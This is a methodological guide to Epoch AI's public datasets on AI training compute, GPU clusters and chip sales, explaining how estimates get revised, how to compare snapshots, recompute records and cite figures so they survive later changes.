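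A "Confirmed" cluster can still have an inaccurate cost estimate. Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee, is rated "Confirmed" because an official website gives its details. Epoch AI's staff calculated from its 37,632 AMD chips that the hardware cost $967 million, using a method described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the dataset. That is 56% more than the reported cost of $600 million, or $620 million in 2025 dollars.

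The dataset has separate columns for calculated and reported costs, so anyone can make this comparison. A third column, "Hardware Cost", uses the reported cost where available and the calculated cost otherwise, so for Frontier it has the more reliable $620 million. But only 28 of the 482 records have a reported cost, while 384 have a "Hardware Cost", so at least 93% of those values are calculated. If the method overestimated the other clusters by as much as it did Frontier, a total for the whole dataset would be far too high.

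Frontier alone can't show whether that is the case, because the government may have received a discount or the reported price may not cover the same equipment as the calculation. Comparing the calculated and reported costs of all 28 clusters would show whether the calculated cost is usually higher. But the results might not apply to private clusters, because public institutions are probably more likely than companies to publish what they paid.

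Power is easier to check, because 80 records have a reported figure. Judging by the number of values in each column, about 75 of them also have a calculated one. Frontier's reported power is 40 MW, and its calculated power is 40.07 MW. It makes sense that the staff can calculate power more accurately than cost, since manufacturers publish how much power a chip draws but large buyers negotiate its price. A comparison for Chinese clusters would be less exact, because Epoch AI rounds their published values to one significant figure.

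## Measuring how often figures change

Epoch AI logs many of the revisions to its data center estimates, but not those to its model records. An outsider can still find revisions to the model records by comparing snapshots of the database from two dates. Nobody appears to have published a revision rate for the models database, but a few partial snapshots are public, and they show some surprisingly large changes.

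### How to compare two snapshots

The basic measure is the revision factor, which is the larger of the old and new values divided by the smaller. A change from 2e25 to 1e25 FLOP has a revision factor of 2, and so does a change from 1e25 to 2e25. An unchanged value has a factor of 1. Measuring revisions takes six steps:

1. Match the records in the two snapshots by model name.
2. Look for renamed models among the records without a match.
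3. Set aside the records that still have no match, which Epoch AI has added or removed.
4. Set aside the records that lack a training compute value in either snapshot.
5. Calculate the revision factor for each remaining record.
6. Report the share of values that changed, the median revision factor and the share of new values that fall outside the original interval.

If fewer than half of the values changed, the median revision factor for all records is 1, so a separate median for the changed values is useful. A count of how many values rose and fell is also useful, because the revision factor doesn't show the direction of a change.

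The last figure in step 6 uses the confidence label from the older snapshot. Checking a new value against that label's interval is a weaker test than comparing an estimate with a developer's disclosure, because the new value may also be an estimate and could be less accurate than the old one.

### Changes that are not revisions

The database identifies each record by the model's name, which is the primary key. Epoch AI says names should be unique, but staff can change them. Grok-3 appears as "Grok 3" in a later table, and Llama 4 Behemoth has become "Llama 4 Behemoth (preview)". A comparison by exact name would count these as two removals and two additions, and would miss the change in Grok-3's compute value.

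Matching the leftover records by developer and publication date catches most renamed models, but the match has to allow for some difference between dates. When the staff know only the month of publication, they enter the 15th, and when they know only the year, they enter July 1. The date can therefore move by up to about two weeks or six months once they find the exact day.

A value that fills a blank is not a revision either. In August 2026, for example, Epoch AI had a parameter count for the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 but no estimate of its training compute. If the staff add one later, there will be no old value to divide the new one by.

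Rounding can also look like a revision. An early 2025 copy of the database lists 3.35e25 FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while two of Epoch AI's web pages give 3.4e25 and 3.3e25. Comparing unrounded values can also produce false revisions. The same copy lists Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5.0000000001e25 and GPT-4o at about 3.810001e25, so removing the stray last digits would count as two revisions. Ignoring changes below 1% in full files and below about 10% in rounded tables would avoid both problems.

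The right date to use for a snapshot is the retrieval date. Our World in Data's chart pages give March 12, 2025, as the date of the last update, even where the data come from September 2025, March 2026 or November 2026. The archiving date can mislead too, since a page archived on April 17, 2026, has data from March 7.

A model can also leave the notable-models file without leaving the database. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's documentation page *Inclusion*, a model can qualify as notable if its training cost at least $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is higher. If that model is Grok 4, at an estimated $490 million, the threshold is $4.9 million. Cutting the estimate to $320 million would lower the threshold to $3.2 million, and other models could become notable without any change to their own records. Comparing the full files avoids this problem.

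### The changed definition of "frontier model"

Epoch AI has used at least three definitions of the largest models of their time. Sevilla and colleagues first chose their "large-scale" models by intuition, then found a statistical rule that fitted the choice. Under this rule, a model's log compute had to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window.

In its 2024 analysis of growth in training compute, Epoch AI switched to the top 10 models by compute at the time of release. It considered this simpler and less sensitive to outliers. The documentation from June 2026 still has this definition, but the current data page uses the top 5. By November 5, 2026, Epoch AI was also using the top 5 for its main growth figure.

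In Epoch AI's September 2025 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked sixth by compute when it came out, so it would be a frontier model under the June 2026 definition but not the current one. Its status could also change if the staff revised another model's record. For example, if they cut GLM-4-Plus from 3.6e25 to 3.2e25 FLOP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would move up to fifth. A model's entry in the frontier column can therefore change without anyone revising that model's compute.

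Switching from the top 10 to the top 5 should have little effect on the estimate of long-run growth. Epoch AI tested every cutoff from 5 to 20 on its 2024 data and found growth of 5.2x to 5.4x a year since 2010. The earlier switch from the statistical rule to the top 10 had a much larger effect, raising the estimate from 3.7x to 5.3x a year on the same data.

Outside users sometimes define their own sets of models. The project behind *Data Dictionary* tried the top 10 models of the preceding year, each organization's largest model in each calendar year, and all models of at least 1e23 FLOP. Because the last definition uses a fixed threshold, it includes more and more models that are far from the largest of their time.

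### An automatic comparison from August 2026

The most complete public comparison is Our World in Data's *data-diff* (2026), a report that its software generated after downloading a new version of Epoch AI's data. It compares copies from August 19 and August 30, 2026, each with about 1,050 notable models:

| Type of change | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Added | 3 |
| Removed | 1 |
| Changed domain | 1 |
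| Changed training compute | 0 |
| Changed parameters or dataset size | 0 |
| Changed publication date | 0 |

The three new models were MiniMax-M3, LongCat-2.0 and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Only LongCat-2.0 had a compute value, about 1.01e25 FLOP. The removed model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, had no compute value. Epoch AI may have merged it with another DeepSeek record or decided that it wasn't notable. Qwen 3.8 Max's domain changed from "Language" to "Multiple domains".

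The summary at the top of the report could make the changes look more extensive than they were, because it lists differences in all six datasets and classes two of them as large. Five of the datasets are versions of the same Epoch AI data, and the two differences were classed as large because those versions no longer included the DeepSeek model. In the sixth dataset, which covers a mathematics benchmark, only the access date had changed.

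Eleven days without a revised compute value is too short a period to establish a yearly rate. Epoch AI had at least 428 notable models with a compute value in 2025. If 428 values could have changed, seeing no changes is compatible at the 95% level with a true rate of up to 0.7% every 11 days, or about a fifth of all values over a year. This limit assumes that revisions are independent and evenly spread, but staff may revise many records at once.

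Our World in Data's archived pages could support a longer comparison. The pages describe the data but don't list the values for each model, so the comparison would have to use the data files behind the charts.

### Revisions to the largest models

Three tables from Epoch AI allow a comparison over several months of 2025. None has an exact date, but the newest model in each shows the earliest it could be from:

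- *Compute-intensive models*, an online copy of part of the database, has Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 24, 2025.
- The list of models above 1e25 FLOP has Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.
- A table of notable models since 2010 has Qwen3-Max, from September 5, 2025.

The 16 largest models in the first table have the same compute values in the second, apart from rounding. Between the second and third, there were more changes. The two have 22 models with compute values in common, including the two renamed ones, and four of the values differ by more than rounding:

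| Model | Earlier value (FLOP) | Later value (FLOP) | Revision factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | 2.1e26 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | 2.7e25 | 1.3 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6e26 | 3.5e26 | 1.3 |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0e25 | 8.0e24 | 1.3 |

The values changed for four of the 22 models, or 18%. The median revision factor is 1 across all 22 models and 1.3 among the four that changed. With so few models, the 95% interval for the share that changed is wide, from about 5% to 40%.

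The new figures for all four models are probably within their original intervals. In the first table, Grok-3 was labeled Confident and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was labeled Speculative, and a change by a factor of 1.3 is well within the interval for either label. The change for Inflection-2.5 is also well within its interval, whatever its label was. GPT-4.5's new figure would be outside its interval only if the old one was labeled Confident. That is unlikely, because Epoch AI had estimated the old figure from benchmark scores, and none of the benchmark-based estimates among the 16 largest models was labeled Confident.

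The new value for GPT-4.5 is much closer to the 2.6e26 implied by the middle values in Epoch AI's spending analysis. The value for Grok-3 has moved more than halfway, on a logarithmic scale, toward an outside commenter's proposed 3e26. Readers who still use the list of models above 1e25 FLOP should check both values in a current file.

These 22 models are a poor sample of the whole database. Most are closed models whose developers disclosed little, so their values may change more often than average. The staff have less reason to revisit a small university model with a published parameter count and training time.

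### Two revisions by a factor of more than 100

The largest revisions in the public copies are to much older records. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) stated that two models from 2017 exceeded 1e23 FLOP and that the first models of this size were for playing games. The two models were almost certainly AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play Go. Epoch AI had identified both as compute outliers earlier in 2024.

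The September 2025 table gives AlphaGo Master 3.4e20 FLOP and AlphaGo Zero 6.5e20. If both were above 1e23 before, their values fell by factors of at least 290 and 150, far more than even a Speculative label allows. Sevilla and colleagues cite Alex Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3's value is 3.1e23, so the old value for AlphaGo Zero was probably about 2e23.

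The count of large models supports this reading. In October 2024, Epoch AI counted five models above 1e23 FLOP by 2020. The September 2025 table has three: DeepMind's AlphaStar, Google's Meena and GPT-3. The two AlphaGo models would account for the difference.

A change of definition may be the cause. According to Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, most of the compute for the two AlphaGo models went into simulating games to generate training data. If the staff stopped counting those games, both values would fall sharply without any new information about the models. But AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, is still listed at 1.1e23, so the staff may not have treated all game-playing systems alike. The notes for each record may give the reason.

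A procedure that looked only at recent closed models would miss these two revisions. Reporting only the median change would also hide them, because two changes by a factor of over 100 would have little or no effect on the median for several hundred records.

### How the growth figure has changed

Epoch AI's best-known summary figure, drawn from many records, is the yearly growth in training compute. It has appeared as a doubling every six months, as 4–5x a year, as 4.4x and as 5x. These figures mostly describe different models and periods, so they are not good evidence of a gradual acceleration.

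Some of the difference is rounding. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) a year, so doubling every six months is exactly 4x a year. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues actually found a doubling time of 5.6 months for all their models since 2010, which is 4.4x a year, the same rate that Epoch AI gave in 2025.

| Published | Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
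|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.4x | 3.8x–5.3x (95%) |
| 2024 | Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x–4.6x |
| 2024 | Top 10 | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x–5.7x |
| 2024 | Top 10, without the two AlphaGo models | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6x–4.9x |
| 2024 | Top 10 language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x–7.3x |
| 2025 | 428 notable models | Since 2010 | 4.7x | 4.3x–5.2x |
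| August 2026 | Notable models | 2010–2026 | 4.3x | Not given |
| 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5x | 4x–6x |

The 2024 rows all come from one Epoch AI analysis using one version of the data, so revised records can't explain the differences between them. Switching from all notable models to the top 10 raised the growth estimate from 4.1x to 5.3x. Starting in 2018 instead of 2010 then lowered it to 4.2x. Epoch AI recommended summarizing the results as 4–5x, which describes the spread between these estimates rather than the uncertainty in any one of them.

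The choice of models can matter even more. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024. The rate was high because these models started small and caught up with the largest models in other fields around 2020. Training compute for the largest language models alone grew 5.0x a year after mid-2020.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives growth of 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020, and another Epoch AI page gives an interval of 4x to 6x. The estimate has barely moved in two years, although Epoch AI now uses the top 5 models instead of the top 10. Comparing it with the 4.4x for all notable models since 2010 would suggest an acceleration that comes mainly from the choice of models and period.

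Revised records could account for part of the differences among the four estimates for notable models since 2010, which are 4.4x, 4.1x, 4.7x and 4.3x. But Epoch AI also added many models between these estimates, and the number with a compute value rose from 98 in the 2022 study to 333 in 2024. The estimates differ by at most 0.6x, and the three published intervals overlap, so revisions probably had a small effect unless the added models cancelled it out. Isolating that effect would require repeating an old regression on the same models with only the revised values changed.

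The page gives the 2025 figure as 4.4x in its opening sentence and 4.7x in its results table, so anyone quoting a growth rate from it should say which of the two they are using. The analysis may also be older than the list of models beside it, because its method section refers to a database of over 2,700 models, while Epoch AI had more than 3,000 by September 18, 2025.

### How much one record can matter

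Growth between two models depends heavily on each model's value. The formula is:

yearly growth = (later compute ÷ earlier compute)^(1 ÷ years between them)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, about 1.93 years later. With GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP, the result depends on which value the calculation uses for Grok-3:

| Value for Grok-3 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth per year |
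|---|---|---|
| 4.6e26 (Epoch AI's earlier value) | 21.9 | 4.9x |
| 3.5e26 (Epoch AI's later value) | 16.7 | 4.3x |
| 3e26 (outside commenter) | 14.3 | 4.0x |

The uncertainty about GPT-4's training compute affects the estimated growth rate more than the dispute over Grok-3's does. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 is 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. If Grok-3 used 3.5e26 FLOP, training compute grew 7.0x a year between the two models using the low end of that interval, and 2.9x a year using the high end.

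A longer period reduces the effect because it spreads the same error over more years. The three values for Grok-3 give growth of 4.7x, 4.4x and 4.3x a year when measured from GPT-3, which came out in May 2020.

A large enough revision can still reverse the conclusion. Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled after 2018, partly because GPT-3 was estimated to have used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. That is growth of about 17% a year over the 2.6 years between them. With the later estimate for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used almost 480 times as much, which is more than tenfold growth a year.

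### Why a regression moves less

Epoch AI normally fits a straight line through the logarithms of all the compute values. The slope of the line gives the growth rate, and each record has only a small influence on it. If one value changes, the slope changes by:

change in slope = (years from average date × change in log₁₀ of compute) ÷ (number of models × variance of the dates)

Cutting Grok-3's training compute estimate from 4.6e26 to 3e26 FLOP lowers a growth rate of 4.7x per year by less than 0.01. The cut lowers the base-10 logarithm of the estimate by 0.19. To get the change in the regression slope, multiply 0.19 by Grok-3's distance from the average release date, then divide by the sum of every model's squared distance from that date. The 428 models in the September 2025 table have an average date of about October 2020 and a standard deviation of about 3.5 years, so the sum is 428 ×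 3.5², or about 5,200. Grok-3 came out about 4.35 years after the average date, so the slope falls by about 0.00016.

Even the two AlphaGo revisions have little effect on this regression. Dividing both values by about 300 would raise the growth estimate of 4.7x by only about 0.03. The old values mattered far more in an analysis of just the largest models, where Epoch AI found growth of 3.3x a year since 2018 with the two models included at those values and 4.2x without them.

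Between August 19 and August 30, 2026, the only change to the compute data in Our World in Data's comparison was the addition of LongCat-2.0. Adding this one record raised the annual growth implied by the endpoints of the fitted line from 4.275x to 4.278x.

Regressions over a few models don't have this protection. When Epoch AI used only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, it estimated growth of 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. The frontier set had 138 models in late November 2026, still far fewer than the notable set.

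A regression also does little to correct errors that many records share. If the true values from January 2024 onward were all twice those listed in the September 2025 table, growth would be about 4.9x a year instead of 4.7x. Epoch AI assumes in its analysis that its estimates are unbiased, so the published interval doesn't allow for this kind of error.

### Counting models above 1e25 FLOP

A count of models above a threshold is more sensitive to small revisions than a regression is, because a value just above the threshold can drop below it. On Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 1e25 FLOP, 25 have a compute value, and six of those are at or below 1.2e25. The estimate for one of the six, Inflection-2.5, has since fallen to 8.0e24, low enough to remove it from the count.

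LongCat-2.0 would be an even closer case. Its recorded compute matches the standard formula with a dataset of 35 trillion tokens and 48 billion active parameters. With 47 billion, the result would be 9.9e24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

Epoch AI lists 33 models above the threshold and can't confidently rule out 22 others. If all 22 were above it, the count would be 55. Some of the 33 listed models may not belong there, so 33 and 55 aren't the bounds of a statistical interval.

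The case for including the video generators Sora and Veo 2 looks weaker in the later data. Epoch AI included them partly because they outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, but the September 2025 table puts Movie Gen Video at 1.6e24 FLOP, less than a sixth of the 1e25 threshold. A model could outperform Movie Gen and still be well below the threshold, so the case for including them now depends more on how much computing power OpenAI and Google had available.

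## Reproducing and citing an estimate from the open data

When Epoch AI cut its figure for Grok-3 from 4.6e26 to 3.5e26 FLOP, citations of the first value no longer matched the database. Anyone who had kept the file and its notes could still defend a citation of the old value. Readers can repeat many of Epoch AI's calculations, but they have to keep their own records of earlier versions of the data.

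### What the license covers

Epoch AI publishes its data under the Creative Commons Attribution license (CC BY). Anyone may copy, republish and adapt the data without asking permission, even commercially, if they credit Epoch AI, link to the license and say whether they changed anything.

The license doesn't guarantee that the figures are right or require Epoch AI to keep old files. It also doesn't give readers any rights to the evidence behind an estimate, such as a news article or a paid analyst report.

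Epoch AI has no archive of past versions of its data, but the license allows readers to build one. Someone who saved the models file in 2024, for example, may publish that copy today.

### Why an access date is weak identification

Epoch AI overwrites the models file daily at a fixed web address. Its documentation and download pages offer no numbered versions, archived files or permanent identifiers such as DOIs. The chip sales downloads also include only the current files.

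Epoch AI's ready-made citation for the models data gives July 2025 as the publication date no matter when the reader downloaded the file, so only the access date shows which version the reader used. The citation in the older chip sales documentation by You and colleagues has a blank access date, so anyone who pastes it without filling in the date doesn't identify which version they used.

Two people can also download different data on the same day. Epoch AI updates the hosted file once a day, but a table exported from the website includes any changes made since the last update.

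Epoch AI also provides a few lines of Python that read the file directly from its web address. They are convenient but don't save a copy, so the same script can give a different result next month without warning. A renamed column at least causes a visible error. For example, the column for a model's name was "System" in Epoch AI's 2024 guide and is now "Model".

### Recomputing one record

The simplest check is to redo the arithmetic in a record's notes:

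1. Find the model in the full file and make sure it appears only once. Malik found 15 duplicate entries in March 2026.
2. Look up each input from the notes in the source that the record links to.
3. Repeat the calculation and compare the result with the recorded value.
4. Change the inputs that Epoch AI's staff assumed and see how far the result moves.

For Image GPT, the calculation in Epoch AI's documentation is:

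2,500 V100-days × 125e12 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds = 8.1e21 FLOP

Malik's profile of the database provides a range of alternatives to the assumed utilization of 0.3, because 61 records had a utilization figure:

| Utilization | Result (FLOP) | Compared with 8.1e21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.171 (lowest in the database) | 4.6e21 | 1.8 times lower |
| 0.3 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 8.1e21 | Same |
| 0.365 (median) | 9.9e21 | 1.2 times higher |
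| 0.560 (highest) | 1.5e22 | 1.9 times higher |

All of these results are within a factor of 3 of the original. The number format changes the estimate much more, so it is the most useful single assumption to check. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic because a major company trained the model in 2020. At 32 bits, a V100's peak is 15.7 trillion operations a second, and the same calculation gives 1.0e21 FLOP, eight times less.

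Recalculating an estimate can also reveal mistakes. Epoch AI's documentation includes an operation count for the original transformer, a translation model that Google researchers published in 2017, and arrives at 6.97e18 FLOP. The multiplication is correct, but one input is wrong. Each of the model's 16 attention heads (the parts that relate tokens to one another) reads all 1,024 numbers that represent a token, but the example uses 64. Using 1,024 raises the total by a third, to 9.3e18 FLOP.

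The standard formula of 6 × parameters × tokens would have revealed the problem, since it gives 9.6e18 FLOP for 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion tokens. The example's parameter count has the same error but still comes out close to the published 213 million because a second error cancels the first. The example counts three separate vocabulary tables, while the real model uses one table for all three purposes.

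The notes are safer to read in the downloaded file than on the website. Epoch AI's page about the record fields shows the operation count for Llama 2-70B as "670B2T", presumably because the web page treated the asterisks in "6\*70B\*2T" as formatting.

The same kind of check may explain why Epoch AI's calculated cost for the Frontier supercomputer, $967 million, is so far above the reported cost. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025), the staff multiply the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the servers, 1.23 for networking and 0.85 for a bulk discount. Dividing $967 million by these factors and by Frontier's 37,632 chips gives a price of about $15,000 per chip. But You and colleagues assumed $8,000 to $12,000 for the same AMD chip when they estimated AMD's sales. At $10,000 per chip, Frontier would cost $645 million, just 4% more than the reported cost in 2025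 dollars.

### Records that outsiders can't fully check

About 62% of the model records have no compute value, and some of the existing values depend on evidence that outsiders can't inspect. Epoch AI acknowledges that it sometimes uses leaked sources. A reader can repeat every step of the GPT-4 estimate and still not know whether the secondhand reports about the model's hardware are true.

Public sources can disappear too. The models database has a column for archived links, but according to Malik's figures, only 22 of 3,237 records used it in March 2026, while 3,202 had an ordinary link. For GPU clusters, Epoch AI generally links to copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Anyone who relies on a model record should save the source as well as the data.

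Epoch AI conceals the names of Chinese GPU clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. It says this protects its public sources and makes owners less likely to remove information. It adopted the policy after reports that Chinese organizations had become less open because American think tanks were drawing attention to what they published. Epoch AI may give some trusted researchers the full data on request.

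The effect of the rounding depends on the first digit. A cluster listed with 10,000 chips could have between 9,500 and 15,000, while one listed with 90,000 has between 85,000 and 95,000. Recomputing a cluster's performance from its chip count can therefore give a result that differs from the listed one by tens of percent, even if Epoch AI made no mistake. Adding up many clusters reduces the discrepancy because some of the rounding errors cancel out.

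Of the 482 cluster records, 428 include the number of chips, but only 286 have a source and only 283 name the main type of chip. Anonymization probably explains much of this gap. Anonymizing records is reasonable if publishing a link would lead an owner to delete the page, but most readers then have to take these records on trust.

### Rerunning a model with public code

Chip estimates combine too many uncertain inputs to check by hand. Epoch AI has published notebooks for its Nvidia, AMD and Google TPU estimates in a code repository called ai-chip-counts. Its methodology doesn't link to equivalent code for Amazon, Huawei or the Chinese chip maker Cambricon. The Cambricon estimate relies on the company's 2025 annual report.

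To check one of the models with public code:

1. Save a copy of the code and record its version.
2. Run it unchanged and compare the totals with the published data.
3. Compare the inputs in the code with those in the documentation.
4. Change one assumption at a time and run it again.

Small differences in the second step are normal because the code repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input and reports the median, which can vary slightly from run to run. The periods may also not match, because the notebooks still produce some results by fiscal quarter, so cumulative totals are again easier to compare.

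The third step is easy to skip, but it could have caught the price bug that Epoch AI found in its Nvidia code. Just rerunning that code would have reproduced the same wrong answer.

The price table in the documentation also has a small inconsistency. It gives a range of $27,000 to $35,000 for H100s in both 2022 and 2023, but lists the geometric mean as about $29,600 for 2022 and $30,700 for 2023. The 2023 mean fits that range, but the 2022 mean would fit a range starting at $25,000, so a reader may want to check which lower limit the code uses. The effect is probably minor, since Nvidia sold few H100s in 2022.

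For the fourth step, the average price of H100s and H200s is a good input to vary. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from these chips through October 2025. An average price of $30,000 gives 4.2 million chips, and $25,000 gives 5 million. Nvidia's Jensen Huang put revenue at $100 billion from 4 million chips, or $25,000 each. Using Huang's implied price therefore moves the estimate further from his count. Epoch AI's possible explanations for the discrepancy include rounding by Huang and revenue from other server equipment.

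The shape of the distribution matters less. In January 2026, Epoch AI switched its AMD prices from a uniform distribution, in which every price in the range is equally likely, to a lognormal one. For a range of $10,000 to $20,000, the switch lowers the median price from $15,000 to about $14,100 and raises the estimated number of chips by 6%.

Epoch AI has also published its benchmark imputation method as a notebook, *Compute Estimation from Benchmark Scores*. A reader can remove one benchmark or reference model and see how much the estimate changes. The notebook's output may differ from the value in the database if the staff combined it with other evidence, as they did for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4 also have their own notebooks. For Grok-2 and Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI links to written documents instead, so a reader can follow the reasoning but has no code to run.

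### Rebuilding a chart from a past date

Reproducing an old chart requires a snapshot that somebody kept. With one in hand, there are three steps:

1. Confirm the date on which the person retrieved the data.
2. Find out which models the chart included under the definitions of the time.
3. Apply those rules to the old values and compare the number of points with any count published alongside the chart.

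If you rebuild an old chart by deleting every model released after the chart's date from the current file, the data will still include all the later revisions and the older models that Epoch AI added afterward. An October 2024 chart of large models rebuilt this way would probably lack the two AlphaGo systems from 2017.

The project behind *Data Dictionary* kept a usable snapshot by storing the raw notable-models file and recording its retrieval date (May 2, 2026) and row count (1,011). Anyone who receives a copy can count the rows to check whether it is complete. The project also saved Epoch AI's frontier and large-scale files for cross-checking.

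The documentation is worth saving too. Epoch AI's changelog records the old and new estimates for Amazon's Trainium2 chips, but not the full argument for the old one. Readers can still follow that argument because a copy of You and colleagues' original text survives.

### Using someone else's copy

Our World in Data gives its archived pages permanent addresses that include the date and time, which Epoch AI doesn't do for its files. Examples include *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025), archived on October 7, 2025, and *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year* (2025), archived on June 24. A chart of yearly counts like the second can confirm an old total but doesn't give any model's compute value.

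The retrieval date identifies the data, but the access date in a suggested citation can be later. On its current page for notable models, Our World in Data suggests an access date of November 30, 2026, for data it retrieved on November 26. The suggested citation points to the archived page, but the code examples fetch the live file, which will change.

DataHub's copy from March 19, 2026, is more detailed, but its row counts appear to include line breaks inside notes. Malik opened the same four files in March with software that handles line breaks correctly:

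| File | DataHub's count | Malik's count |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 21,600 | 3,237 |
| Notable models | 7,400 | 981 |
| Large-scale models | 3,600 | 491 |
| Frontier models | 1,600 | 137 |

The size of the difference fits this explanation. The full file has about 18,400 more lines than records, or an average of 3.3 extra lines for each of the 5,538 cells with line breaks. That is plausible for notes with several steps of arithmetic.

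The file size supports the same explanation. DataHub's full file is 5.72 MB, which would average only about 265 characters per record if it held 21,600 records. Most records include a paper's abstract, and the Llama 2 abstract alone has over 600 characters. With 3,237 records, the average is a more plausible 1,770 characters.

DataHub's *Epoch Data on AI Models* describes the database as having "over 2800" models but lists about 21,000 entries for the full file. The copy probably has the right number of models, with only the description wrong.

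The trend line for 2010 to 2023 in DataHub's chart rises from 1e17 to 1.52e22 FLOP, or 2.5x a year, but its label gives about 3.8x. Neither growth rate should be cited as Epoch AI's estimate. DataHub also describes its file addresses as permanent, but the contents of the files may still change.

Some copies leave out the history. GDELT Cloud, a data service, loads Epoch AI's files into its own system and provides only the latest cumulative chip sales for each designer. Users can look up a current total there, but they can't see how sales grew or what an earlier estimate was.

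### Choosing which version counts

People sometimes have to decide in advance which version of an estimate they will use. For example, the prediction market question *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* on Manifold settles on OpenAI's figure if the company reports one, and otherwise on the first credible estimate in Epoch AI's database.

This prevents a later revision from changing who won. The possible answers are ranges, including 5e25 to 1.5e26, 1.5e26 to 4.5e26, and 4.5e26 to 1.4e27 FLOP. If the question had been about GPT-4.5, the first estimate of 6.4e25 would have fallen in the lowest of these three ranges, and the revised estimate of 2.1e26 in the middle one. Grok-3's revision would also have changed the answer, from the highest range to the middle one.

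The rule also assigns an estimate that falls exactly on a boundary to the higher range. But it doesn't define "credible", and someone still has to notice the first estimate and save it. Epoch AI's September 2025 article comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 wouldn't be enough to choose a range, because it gives no compute figure for GPT-5.

First estimates are useful for settling bets because they don't change, but they may be less accurate than later ones. For research, it is usually better to cite the latest value, with enough detail for others to find the version of the data it came from.

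### How to cite a figure

A citation that will survive a revision needs six pieces of information:

1. **Value:** Give the compute in FLOP and the model's exact name in the database.
2. **Label:** Include the confidence label, plus the record's own interval if it has one. Few do: in March 2026, Malik found a lower bound for 26 records and an upper bound for 41.
3. **Method:** State whether the value comes from the developer, an operation count, hardware, cost or benchmark scores.
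4. **Date:** Give the day of the download and the name of the file.
5. **Stored file:** Keep the original file unchanged and publish it if possible. A public data repository can assign it a DOI. A checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, lets others confirm that they have the same file.
6. **Notes:** Copy the record's notes in full, because Epoch AI may rewrite them when it changes the value.

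For someone who downloaded the data on December 1, 2026, a citation for Llama 2-70B could look like this:

> Epoch AI estimates the training compute of Llama 2-70B at 8.1e23 FLOP, based on hardware and operation counting, and rates the estimate "Confident". The figure comes from all_ai_models.csv in Epoch AI's "Data on AI Models" (CC BY), downloaded on December 1, 2026. The supplement includes the original file, its checksum and the notes.

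Anyone who adjusts the value, such as by assuming a different utilization, should give both numbers and explain the change. For a growth rate or a count based on many records, the supplement should also include the code that selects the models. Anyone citing GPU cluster data should also state whether it came from the processed file, which Epoch AI recommends, or the raw file, which includes clusters known only from low-certainty rumors.
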